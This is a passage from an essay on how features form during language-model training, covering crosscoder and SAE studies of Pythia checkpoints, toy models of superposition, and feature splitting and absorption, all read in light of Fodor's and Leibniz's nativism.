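*x̂*ₜ = *b*ₜ + *f*₁*d*ₜ,₁ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₜ,ₙ

On a given token, latent *i* has the same strength *f*ᵢ at every checkpoint, but its direction *d*ₜ,ᵢ can differ between checkpoints.

Ge and colleagues use the length of each of these directions, the decoder norm, to measure how strongly a feature is present at a checkpoint. Unlike in an ordinary SAE, this length can vary. The crosscoder's loss penalizes reconstruction errors at every checkpoint and adds a penalty that grows with *f*ᵢ‖*d*ₜ,ᵢ‖, the size of each latent's contribution. Suppose a latent fires on plural nouns, but the activations at step 100 are the same whether or not the noun is plural. Any contribution from the latent at step 100 would then worsen the reconstruction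 and increase the penalty, so its direction there shrinks almost to zero.

They checked the measure by training probes to predict, from one checkpoint's activations, whether a given latent fires. Probe error tended to be lower when the norm was larger, with an average correlation of −0.87. This makes the norm a reasonable guide to how much information the activations carry about a latent, but not to whether the model uses that information.

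The shared strengths are computed from all the checkpoints together, so a large norm at step 0 means only that the random network's activity correlates with a pattern that trained networks helped to define. Baek and colleagues similarly needed labeled pictures to find face units in a random network.

### Features that fade and features that form

Ge and colleagues studied the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B at 32 checkpoints from step 0 to step 143,000, 20 of them before step 10,000. Their largest crosscoders had 98,304 latents for the small model and 32,768 for the large one. Most latents belonged to one of two groups.

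The first group, which Ge and colleagues call initialization features, is present in the random network. The norms of these features drop suddenly near step 128, recover, and then gradually decay. Initialization features make up most of the latents in the first two layers of Pythia-160M. In a version of GPT-2 that Ge and colleagues also examined, such features carried information about individual tokens, much like the SAE latents in other random transformers.

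The second group, emergent features, begins to form mainly around step 1,000. Some appear abruptly and others gradually, and they peak at different times. Most then last for more than 60% of the checkpoints. The same two groups appeared in two more Pythia-160M models with different random seeds, and GPT-2's emergent features also began to rise around step 1,000.

The features in the first group exist before learning and survive part of it, so a nativist can fairly cite them as evidence. But they weaken as training continues, while the later features grow.

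Ge and colleagues also found that a typical feature's direction before step 1,000 was nearly orthogonal to its direction afterward. Directions then rotated slowly, and the final ones still resembled those from just after the change. However, these averages cover the emergent features, whose vectors are very short before step 1,000. The direction of such a short vector may be mostly noise, so the result could mean only that these features had no meaningful direction before then.

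The model's predictions improve rapidly before most emergent features appear. To find out what it learns in that period, Ge and colleagues compared its predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and of pairs of tokens. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P* log(*P*/*Q*),

which is zero when the predicted probabilities *P* equal the real frequencies *Q*. Both divergences quickly fell to low values. At about the same time, the loss approached the lowest value that a model could reach from these frequencies alone. Ge and colleagues therefore propose two phases, a statistical learning phase, in which the model fits these simple frequencies, and a feature learning phase. Hoogland and colleagues' much smaller model also began by predicting from the current token alone.

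More complex features had a weak tendency to appear later. Another language model rated the complexity of 100 emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts united by a theme). The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with when the features peaked, which accounts for about 10% of the variation. The ratings measure the variety of contexts in which a feature fires, not whether it has parts, so they can't show that late features are compounds of early ones.

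At least some emergent features contribute to the model's behavior. To continue "The teachers near the desk" with "are", a model has to keep track of the plural "teachers" past the singular "desk". In Pythia-160M, features for plural nouns formed first, followed by features that mark phrases like "near the desk" and where they end. Removing a few tens of the most important features disrupted the model's choice of verb, and keeping only those features largely preserved it. Random sets of the same size had much less effect.

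### From word fragments to grammar

A feature can be present long before it affects the model's output, or affect it for only part of training. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on three checkpoints at a time and measured each latent's indirect effect, which is the change in the model's preference for the correct verb when the latent's activation is set to zero. They then divided the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the total for all three. The table gives these shares for four latents in Pythia-1B, with checkpoints labeled by the number of training tokens.

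| Latent responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The fragment "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Pythia processes about two million tokens per step, so the first two checkpoints fall near steps 500 and 2,000, on either side of the change that Ge and colleagues found. Early on, the important latents mostly detected particular fragments and word forms, while later ones detected grammatical classes. Accuracy on these tests rose from chance to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens and then stayed flat. New grammatical features continued to gain influence after that, whereas in modular addition the circuit formed before behavior improved.

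Bayazit and colleagues also studied BLOOM, a multilingual model. Many of its important early features were specific to one language, such as a detector for English main verbs. By the end of training, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared more of their most important features, while Arabic and Hindi remained more separate. Bayazit and colleagues describe this as separate features merging into shared ones. If they are right, a shared feature might be a compound of the earlier ones. But the crosscoder shows only that some latents lose importance as others gain it, which would also happen if new features replaced the old ones.

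The shares are relative, so 0.99 means that nearly all of a latent's effect occurs at one checkpoint, not that the effect is large. Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee a causal relationship, but earlier work found that such estimates agree well with direct removal.

### About fifty features that last

Another way to follow features is to train a separate SAE on each checkpoint and match the latents afterward. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues did this for Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints, including step 0 (*Features have life history. And we should care*, 2026). They recorded each latent's activation at 20,000 positions in a text sample. They then paired latents from consecutive checkpoints to maximize the total correlation between their activations, and kept only pairs with a correlation of at least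 0.5.

Stecher and colleagues then looked for latents that kept a stable match at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one, and most already existed at step 1,000. About a third were weakly active at step 0. By step 1,000, their firing correlated strongly with their final firing, but their directions were almost unrelated to the final ones. Stecher and colleagues conclude that early training mostly selects which features will last, and that the remaining 99% of training adjusts their directions.

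This is the language-model evidence that most favors selectionism, but the claim about step 0 is weak. The reported share of lasting latents in Pythia-160M that were active at step 0 is 35% in the main text, roughly 40% in a figure caption, and 39% in a table, which would be 20 of the 51. "Weakly active" means firing on between 0.1% and 1% of the sample. These early versions may only be token detectors like those found in other random transformers.

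The lasting features seem to matter as a group. Removing all 51 from Pythia-160M raised the loss by 0.90 nats, while removing 49 similar latents that did not last raised it by 0.57. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the gap is clearer in the larger model, where the increases were 0.52 and 0.14 nats.

In Pythia-160M, almost all of this effect came from the 19 latents that were hardest to interpret, many of which respond to fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text or to the symbol that replaces unreadable characters. Removing those 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats, though this estimate is very uncertain, while removing the other 32, which have clearer meanings, barely changed it. So the model's predictions did not measurably depend on the lasting features that look most like concepts.

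There are also technical reasons for caution. Each SAE was trained on about 256,000 activations, compared with 800 million tokens for the crosscoders of Ge and colleagues. A latent that fires often is probably easier for a new SAE to find again, so some of the apparent persistence may come from the SAEs. Using other random seeds changed the number of lasting latents by at most 12%, which suggests the count is fairly stable but doesn't rule out this bias. Stecher and colleagues also stress that their evidence is correlational and comes from two small models trained on the same data.

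### Carried before it is used

Tracking a latent's norm or firing doesn't show when the rest of the network starts to rely on it. Three studies from 2026 distinguish between the information present in a network's activations and the network's use of that information.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined the unembedding table at successive checkpoints. The test prompts included "The keys to the cabinet", which requires the plural "are". By step 512, a probe on Pythia-6.9B's final activations could distinguish singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, but the model's accuracy in choosing between the two verb forms was still at chance.

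A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose plural subjects produce the activations (3, 1) and singular subjects (3, −1), so only the second number distinguishes them. If the unembedding row for "are" minus the row for "is" equals (1, 0), both kinds of subject score 3 and the model always predicts "are". If training changes that difference to (0, 1), the scores become 1 and −1, and the model predicts the correct verb for each. In Pythia-6.9B, combining the step-512 activations with unembeddings from other intermediate checkpoints still left the verb choice at chance, so the activations probably had to change as well.

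In this respect, the model carried information about subject number before it used that information. The delay depended partly on how fast the unembedding learned. In small models trained to test this, raising only the unembedding's learning rate shortened the delay and had little effect on the final loss. A feature's first effect on behavior can therefore mark when a later part of the network learned to read the feature, rather than when the feature formed.

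The unembedding changes most between steps 512 and 1,600, the range in which Ge and colleagues saw new features begin to form. In a crosscoder fitted to all the chosen checkpoints of Pythia-1B's unembedding, 24% of the features peaked early and then decayed, compared with 0.02% in one fitted only from step 256 onward. A study that begins a few hundred steps into training could therefore miss nearly all the early structure that matters to a nativist.

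Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured when the loss becomes sensitive to a property such as part of speech. They used a probe to find the directions that encode the property, then calculated how much of the loss gradient lies along them. The gradient here is how much the loss would change if the activations moved. If the directions span 16 of 2,048 dimensions, they should contain 1/128 of the squared gradient by chance. If they contain 1/32, four times as much, the score is log₂ 4 = 2. Wang and colleagues subtracted the score of a control probe trained on random labels, so that memorized words would not count.

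The score's first peak came before the steepest improvement in decoding for 11 of 12 properties in Pythia-410M and 9 of 12 in Pythia-1B. So later computation may respond to movement along a direction before activity along that direction tracks the property well. Some properties had several peaks spread over training, which suggests repeated adjustment to the data more than a single triggering event.

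In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) intervened on the activations of seven models to test which features the models use. At each of eight checkpoints, they split the activations into components and looked for a small selection that would preserve a chosen target. They typically had to keep 73% of the components to preserve the activations, counting partly kept ones as fractions, but only 6.6% to preserve the model's predictions. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point with the smaller selection, although it missed about 96% of the variation in the activations.

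That is a reason for caution about crosscoders and SAEs, which learn to reconstruct activations and may use many latents to represent activity that hardly affects predictions. The study does not show when components formed, because Bernas and colleagues say they did not follow individual components over time or identify the first checkpoint at which one became sufficient. They also tested only one prediction per passage, so some of the discarded activity may matter for predicting other tokens.

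### When is it the same feature?

Whether a feature existed earlier in training depends on what counts as the same feature at two checkpoints. The criterion could be its direction, its firing pattern or its function, meaning how later computation uses it.

Direction alone can't be the criterion, because a feature can keep its role while its direction changes, provided that the layers reading it change to match. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with all the weights into and out of them, changes the direction (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), but every input gets the same score as before and the network's output is unchanged.

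Those layers can't use the feature unless they change to match. In the finished Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues replaced the directions of the 51 lasting latents with the ones they had at step 1,000. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats, about as much as removing the latents. The step-1,000 versions fired on much the same tokens, but the finished network couldn't use them.

A crosscoder identifies a feature across checkpoints by its firing pattern, so it can't represent a feature that gradually changes what it responds to as a single latent. It may instead show one latent fading as another forms. Ge and colleagues found an example in three latents that all responded to long passages of repeated text, each during a different stretch of training. Larger dictionaries split this feature's history into more latents, although each checkpoint after step 2,000 used almost exactly one. Whether training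 seems to refine a feature or replace it can therefore depend on dictionary size, which adds to the doubts about treating latents as real units.

Matching separate SAEs can lead to the opposite mistake, because a chain of acceptable matches could connect two latents that fire on quite different tokens. If latent A has a correlation of 0.5 with B, and B has a correlation of 0.5 with C, the correlation between A and C can be anything from −0.5 to 1. Stecher and colleagues guarded against this by comparing the lasting latents at each checkpoint directly with their final versions. That comparison supports the claim that firing settles by step 1,000, but gives much less support to continuity from step 0.

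If function is the criterion, no feature at step 0 is the same as a later one, because the random layers above it don't use it for anything. The same criterion would imply that Pythia-1B's feature for "man" ceased to exist and then returned, because its latent affected the model's choice of verb at 1 billion and 286 billion tokens but hardly at all at 4 billion. That would be an odd conclusion, since the network may only have stopped using the feature for one task.

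A follower of Fodor has a principled reason to judge a latent's content by its firing pattern. In Fodor's theory, a symbol's content depends on what causes the symbol to occur, and he rejected the view that a concept's role in reasoning fixes its meaning. So a latent that fires on the same tokens at step 0 and at the end of training could have the same content throughout, even if its direction or use changes.

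But Fodor also required a symbol that the mind can think with, and a correlation in a random network is not yet such a symbol. The argument also covers few features. Pythia-160M had 2,408 active latents at the end of Stecher and colleagues' study. The 51 lasting latents are about 2% of that total, and only about a third of the 51 were active at step 0.

The choice of criterion matters much less for Ge and colleagues' emergent features, because training produced them by any of the three. At step 0, these features had almost no decoder norm and so no clear direction, simple probes had difficulty predicting when they would fire, and no later layer was using them.

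## Superposition: were the features available from the start?

At step 0, the emergent features that Ge and colleagues tracked had no clear direction. A nativist can reply that the directions already existed, because training does not enlarge the activation space. Superposition, the encoding of more features than there are dimensions, seems to support this reply, because it lets even a small space hold a great many features.

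Researchers came to the idea of superposition through polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites one in ResNet-50, an image classifier, that is highly active for both lipstick and wild boars. One explanation for such neurons is that the network has more features than neurons, so features have to share neurons.

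Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition, though. If two features each lie along one neuron's axis and both directions rotate by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, but the features are still perpendicular. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by the features' directions, not the neurons' responses. Some neurons also seem polysemantic only because words are ambiguous. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applied standard polysemanticity scores to ambiguous words and found that about 57% of the input pairs that activated a flagged neuron shared a word form, as two senses of "bank" do.

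### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, avoided these problems by building small networks whose features they chose themselves. The input *x* is a list of numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network compresses *x* into a shorter list, *h* = *Wx*, and then tries to reconstruct it with the same weights:

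*x̂* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Column *Wᵢ* of the table *W* is the direction of feature *i* in the hidden layer. The product *Wᵢ* · *Wⱼ* is how much feature *j* adds to the output for feature *i*, so features with perpendicular directions don't interfere with each other.

The network benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions only when it has the ReLU and the features are sparse enough. Elhage and colleagues gave one network two hidden dimensions and five features of unequal importance. When the features were never zero, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and left out the rest. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

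A smaller example from Shi and colleagues shows why sparsity matters. Two features, each 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, share one dimension, *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. A positive *h* means that the first feature is present, and a negative *h* means that the second is. The network makes a mistake only when both are present, because *h* is then zero and it outputs zero for both. Its expected squared error is 2*p*², compared with *p* for a network that stores one feature and always outputs zero for the other. When *p* = 0.1, these errors are 0.02 and 0.1.

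In the pentagon, neighboring directions are 72° apart and the others are 144° apart. If every direction has length 1 and only feature 1 is present, at full strength, the five totals before the ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, because cos 72° ≈ 0.31 and cos 144° ≈ −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative totals to 0, but the outputs for the two neighboring features are still 0.31 when they should be 0. A bias of −0.31 removes this interference but also reduces the output for feature 1 to 0.69, a loss that longer directions can make up for.

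| Length of directions | Bias | Feature 1 at strength 1 | Each neighbor | Feature 1 at strength 0.5 | Each neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 1 | −0.31 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 1.203 | −0.447 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 1.170 | −0.282 | 1.09 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0 |

The third row is exact for a feature at full strength but is poor at half strength. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* that the last row is the best compromise for the pentagon when only one feature is present at a time.

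The pentagon can fail badly when two features occur together. The directions of features 1 and 3 sum to a vector that points exactly along feature 2, which lies between them. If both are present at full strength, a network with the values in the last row outputs 0.56 for feature 2, which is absent, and zero for everything else, including the two features that are present. With five features at 90% sparsity, two or more are present on only about 8% of inputs, so such mistakes add little to the network's average error.

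Overlap also makes it harder to tell whether a feature is primitive. In the same network, feature 1 adds 0.42 to the total for feature 2, although the two are unrelated. Someone tracing the circuit might conclude that feature 1 is part of what feature 2 means. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights and regard them as a central obstacle to describing a network's circuits in general, rather than its behavior on one example.

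### Exponentially many directions

The five directions in the pentagon are far from perpendicular, but spaces with many dimensions allow much better arrangements. If one picks two directions at random in *d* dimensions, the chance that the cosine of the angle between them is larger than *ε* in size is at most 2 exp(−*dε*²/2). Among *N* random directions there are fewer than *N*²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that are too close is less than *N*² exp(−*dε*²/2). This is no more than 1 as long as

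*N* ≤ exp(*ε*²*d*/4).

So some set of that many directions must have no pair that is too close. With *ε* = 0.1, every pair is within 6° of perpendicular. The formula guarantees about 28,000 such directions in 4,096 dimensions and about 780 million in 8,192, because doubling the dimension squares the number.

A network may not be able to use all of these directions. Shi and colleagues stress that even well-separated directions can give sums that no decoder can tell apart. The most important quantity is *k*, the number of features present at once. They report a proof by Garg and colleagues that if each feature has to be read back with a single weighted sum, the layer's width must grow almost as fast as *k*². They also cite Adler and Shavit's result that, for certain families of logical tasks, a layer of width *m* could store exponentially many answers as features, but a network of fixed depth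 can compute only on the order of *m*²/log *m* of them. Counting directions can therefore greatly overstate how many features a network could acquire.

### The argument for implicit availability

The nativist's reply from directions can be put as an argument.

1. Every direction that a trained network uses exists in its activation space at initialization.
2. A feature is a direction.
3. So every feature of the trained network was there at initialization.

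The initial space does contain every direction, because ordinary training adds no units. The point holds even if some features need more than one direction. Shi and colleagues mention concepts in language models that span several dimensions and quantities that vary along curves, but the initial space also contains every plane and curve.

The second premise is the problem. Elhage and colleagues say that directions *represent* features, and all the definitions of "feature" they consider concern properties of the input. Interpretability researchers often talk as if features were directions, which is harmless as shorthand, but the toy model shows why the difference matters. If two features in the pentagon trade places, the same two directions then represent different things.

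What a direction represents depends on which inputs push activity along it and how later layers read that activity. In the toy model, one column of *W* sends feature 1 along its direction, and the corresponding row of *W*ᵀ reads it. Both have random values at step 0. Weakening the premise to say that a direction encodes each feature would show only that the encoding directions existed before training. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on six levels, from statistical presence in the activity to a full account of the mechanism. Even the lowest level requires that the activity help predict the feature's value, and a direction alone doesn't meet that requirement.

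The availability of directions does little to explain what a network learns. The plane in which Elhage and colleagues placed their five features contained the same directions at every level of sparsity, but the network acquired two, four or five features depending on the data. The data can also change what the features are. Elhage and colleagues found that when two features always occurred together and there was too little room for both, the network stored their sum along one direction and ignored their difference, although directions for the separate features were also available.

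A direction is also available for any property, such as containing a prime number of e's, whether or not the network ever gains that feature. Availability is therefore at most a precondition for gaining a feature, and it can't explain why a network gains some features and not others.

### What random weights encode

A better argument for the nativist is based on how a random network represents its inputs. Before training, a language model gives every token a random embedding. With 50,000 tokens in 512 dimensions, the cosine between two embeddings typically has a magnitude of about 1/√512 ≈ 0.04. The tokens are therefore already in superposition, at least in the sense that their directions overlap slightly. Unlike an arbitrary direction, each of these also has an input that activates it, which is probably why SAEs find single-word latents in random transformers.

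A random layer can preserve many sparse features without having learned anything. This follows from compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that studies how to recover a long list of numbers from a few weighted sums of them when most of the numbers are zero. If at most *k* of *n* numbers are nonzero, suitable random weights allow exact recovery from on the order of *k* log(*n*/*k*) sums. Shi and colleagues also report a finding by Korznikov and colleagues that is a problem for anti-nativists who rely on SAEs. SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

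But random embeddings only preserve distinctions that tokenization already makes, such as "dog" versus "dogs", and don't group plural nouns together. The recovery procedure also needs the random weights and must solve an optimization problem for every input, which the untrained layers above don't do. In Shi and colleagues' example of two features in one dimension, a weighted sum misses half of the variation in each feature, however sparse the features are. So a layer may carry a feature's full value in a form from which the next layer can't recover it.

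The toy model has the same limitation when used as evidence against nativism. Each feature arrives as a separate number in the input, and the network is trained to output the same features, so it learns to compress distinctions that are already in the input. Elhage and colleagues treat the input as the activity of an imagined larger network in which every feature has its own neuron, so the model doesn't address how those features arise.

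### Two features on one neuron

The nativist can also point to the permanent effects of chance differences at initialization. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are more than enough neurons for all the features, which they call incidental polysemanticity.

Their main model resembles the one above but has at least as many neurons as features. Only one feature is present at a time, and the loss includes a penalty, *λ*, on the size of the weights. Leaving aside interference between features, each weight *w* of feature *i* changes in size at a rate proportional to

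(1 − ‖*Wᵢ*‖²)|*w*| − *λ*.

The first term makes large weights grow faster, while the penalty shrinks all weights at the same rate. Suppose that *λ* is 0.01 and ‖*Wᵢ*‖² is 0.9. A weight of 0.2 then grows at a rate of 0.01, and a weight of 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.005. The neuron that starts with the largest weight for a feature therefore tends to become the only one that encodes it. Neurons compete here much as frequencies do in modular addition.

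Sometimes the same neuron starts with the largest weight, in magnitude, for two features. With *n* features and *m* neurons, the chance of this for any given pair of features is 1/*m*, and there are about *n*²/2 pairs. In half of these cases the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and the neuron stops representing one of them. In the other half the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the interference, and the neuron continues to represent both. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore about *n*²/(4*m*). For 256 features and 4,096 neurons, this is four, even though thousands of neurons are unused. Lecomte and colleagues ran simulations that agreed well with this estimate.

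Sharing a neuron is easy under the model's assumption that two features are never present together, because the neuron never has to represent both at once. Features that often occurred together probably could not share one. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a chance alignment at step 0 can survive to the end of training.

As with the frequencies in modular addition, though, only a feature's location carries over from the start of training. One neuron could come to represent both dogs and airplanes for reasons unrelated to either concept.

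### Making room for a new feature

Chen and colleagues studied the toy model with six features in two dimensions and exactly one feature present at a time. They proved that several arrangements of the weights as regular polygons are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. In training, the loss stays nearly flat while the weights are close to one of these arrangements, then drops quickly as they move to the next. So training doesn't switch features on one at a time and leave the others alone, as one might expect if the features were already present in the activation space.

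In one sequence, the feature directions go from a square to a pentagon. In the square, four features have perpendicular or opposite directions of length 1, with biases of zero, and the network doesn't represent the other two. To fit a fifth feature, the angles between neighbors have to shrink from 90° to 72°. The directions lengthen to 1.17, and the biases fall to −0.28. A new feature therefore changes how the network encodes all the old ones. Elhage and colleagues saw similar jumps in a larger model, where the share of a dimension that each feature occupied changed suddenly as the loss dropped. Directions in a real language model also turn sharply around step 1,000, though nobody has shown that this is the reason.

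The network did not acquire the sixth feature, although a direction for it was available throughout. The pentagon has a loss of 0.069, and the hexagon, which represents all six features, has a loss of 0.048. Chen and colleagues never saw gradient descent move from the pentagon to the hexagon, though they allow that it might happen rarely. The furthest stage in the sequences they report is an improved pentagon, with a loss of 0.062, in which the network outputs the sixth feature's average value, 1/12, whether or not that feature is present in the input. Using the available direction would have reduced the loss by a further 22%.

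A learner that follows Bayes' rule does make this move, typically after 600 to 700 examples. So whether the sixth feature appears depends on the learning method as well as on the space and the data. Chen and colleagues started their training runs near a square or from samples of a Bayesian learner's weights, not from ordinary random weights. Their stages therefore describe how an existing arrangement changes more than how the first directions form.

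### Leibniz's marble

This debate needs a distinction that the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz drew in *New Essays*, written in 1704. John Locke had argued that the mind has no innate ideas. Leibniz replied that some truths are innate, but not merely because the mind can understand them. He called that ability a "naked faculty" and contrasted it with a disposition or preformation. Any block of marble contains every statue, in the sense that a sculptor could carve it. But if the veins in a block trace the figure of Hercules, the block is more disposed to that figure than to others, even though uncovering it takes work.

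Leibniz, a nativist, counted only the second kind of block as a model of innateness. The argument for implicit availability describes the first kind, so it fails by his standard.

Apart from its design, a randomly initialized language model has little predisposition toward particular features. Initialization usually draws every token's embedding from the same distribution, so an initial state with the embeddings for "dog" and "of" exchanged is exactly as likely as the original. On average, then, such a network is no more disposed to learn English than a version of English with its vocabulary shuffled. Any particular random draw does contain biases, such as one neuron's head start on a feature or the best-aligned wave in a neuron of the addition network. These biases influence where in the network a feature will form, but the training data determine which feature it is.

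The network's design adds more systematic biases. The ReLU gives the neurons' axes a special role, and attention makes it easy to compare one token with another. These biases favor certain kinds of computation in every language and on every subject. A moderate nativist can reasonably call them innate, although they are not concepts.

Vision networks are a better candidate for Leibniz's block of marble, whose veins already outline Hercules. If Baek and colleagues are right, random vision networks contain units that respond selectively to faces and some other kinds of object. This would be a real bias toward some figures, even if it mostly favors simple shapes and the untrained network doesn't use it. Marble with such veins would make some statues easier to carve, and on Leibniz's view that might be enough to call them innate. Fodor's argument requires more than a bias, because the learner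 must already be able to think with the concepts.

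## Feature splitting: which features are the primitive ones?

Elhage and colleagues could say exactly when their toy network gained a fifth feature, because they had chosen the features themselves. Nobody has a definitive list of a language model's features. Anyone who asks whether a language model gained a new primitive also assumes that some of its features are primitive and that others are built from them. Researchers mostly rely on SAEs to identify a model's features, and SAEs trained on the same model yield different sets of features.

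### One latent or three

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used an SAE to find features in a one-layer transformer. One latent responded to base64, a code that writes arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger SAE had three latents in its place: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary characters. Researchers call this feature splitting.

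The split has two opposite explanations. The network may have three primitive features, which the smaller SAE combined because it had too few latents. In that case, the larger SAE is closer to the primitives. Alternatively, the network may have one feature for base64 and another for digits, which the larger SAE merged into a compound feature, BASE64 AND DIGIT. The smaller SAE would then be closer to the primitives.

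Some splits are easy to spot and do little harm. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". It also reports a kind of splitting that is harder to notice. In another SAE for the same model, a latent seemed to respond to all tokens that start with S, but it did not fire on "short", and a latent for that word fired instead.

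Chanin and colleagues had trained a probe to find the model's direction for "starts with S". The "short" latent was about a fifth as well aligned with that direction as the main latent, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Removing the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's preference for S when asked for the first letter of "short". When the researchers first removed the part of the latent that lay along the probe's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect. So the model represented "short" as starting with S, but the SAE had included this information in the latent for the word. The researchers call this feature absorption, and they found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had published.

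### Why the sparsity penalty rewards absorption

A toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues shows that absorption follows from what SAEs are trained to do. In it, a parent feature ("starts with S") is present in 25% of inputs, and a child feature ("short") is present in 5%, only when the parent is. The features' directions are perpendicular unit vectors *p* and *c*, so an input with both features is *p* + *c*.

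An SAE with one latent for each feature needs both latents for that input, each at strength 1. The sparsity penalty is proportional to total strength, which is 2 here. The SAE could instead give the child's latent the direction (*p* + *c*)/√2, which also has length 1. This latent alone reproduces the input exactly at strength √2 ≈ 1.41. The parent's latent must then be inactive when the child is present, which the SAE can achieve by subtracting the child's strength from the parent's.

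| Features present | Share of inputs | Cost with separate latents | Cost with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average over all inputs | | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Both solutions reconstruct every input perfectly, but absorption has a sparsity penalty about 10% lower. When Chanin and colleagues made the features independent, the SAE recovered them, because a latent for *p* + *c* can't represent the child when it occurs without the parent.

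A dictionary with more latents than it needs can learn combinations of features even when those features are independent. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes, and every input has one of each. Six latents are enough, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one is active per input. The sparsity penalty favors the nine latents, although the network has only six features.

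### Incomplete when small, composite when large

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary size gives the right list of features. Such a list would have to be unique, complete and atomic (no entry could be divided further). They used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2, each with between 768 and 98,304 latents.

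To test for completeness, they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If a latent made the reconstruction worse, it duplicated something the smaller SAE already represented. If it improved the reconstruction, it carried information the smaller SAE had missed. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

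To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the directions of 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" described each direction as a sum of, on average, four entries from a dictionary of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein was a combination of entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. These entries resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, so a single latent in a large dictionary can correspond to a combination of latents in a smaller one.

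This doesn't establish that the network's concept of Einstein has those parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. Apart from the initial letter, much of the list would also fit Max Planck, so the unexplained part may be what makes the latent about Einstein. Fodor likewise complained that definitions keep including the wrong cases. Still, any activity along the Einstein direction includes some activity along the direction for scientists, and later layers that read the scientist direction will respond to it. That is at least similar to Fodor's requirement that anyone who thinks BROWN COW also thinks BROWN.

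### Same network, same data, different latents

Even SAEs of the same size can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. The SAEs differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a latent as shared if its input weights and its output direction both matched those of the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For a larger SAE on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the figure was 30%.

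With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one were missing from all the others. Some of these unshared latents had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. SAEs that penalize the total strength of latent activations overlapped more than those that only limit how many latents can be active at once.

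Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, traced part of the disagreement to a single dominant direction in the middle layers of language models. In the models they studied, this direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variation in activity. An SAE that only limits the number of active latents can rebuild it from many different combinations of latents. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents with the largest effect on the model's predictions typically had no match in another run. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAEs and added it back to the output, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 latents in the affected models had a match. Across whole dictionaries, however, the share stayed between 44% and 68%, so most of the disagreement has some other cause.

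They also cite a 2026 finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that the subspaces spanned by latents largely recur from run to run, even though individual latents often don't. One would expect this if the SAEs were learning different sets of directions that span the same subspaces.

### Near-random dictionaries

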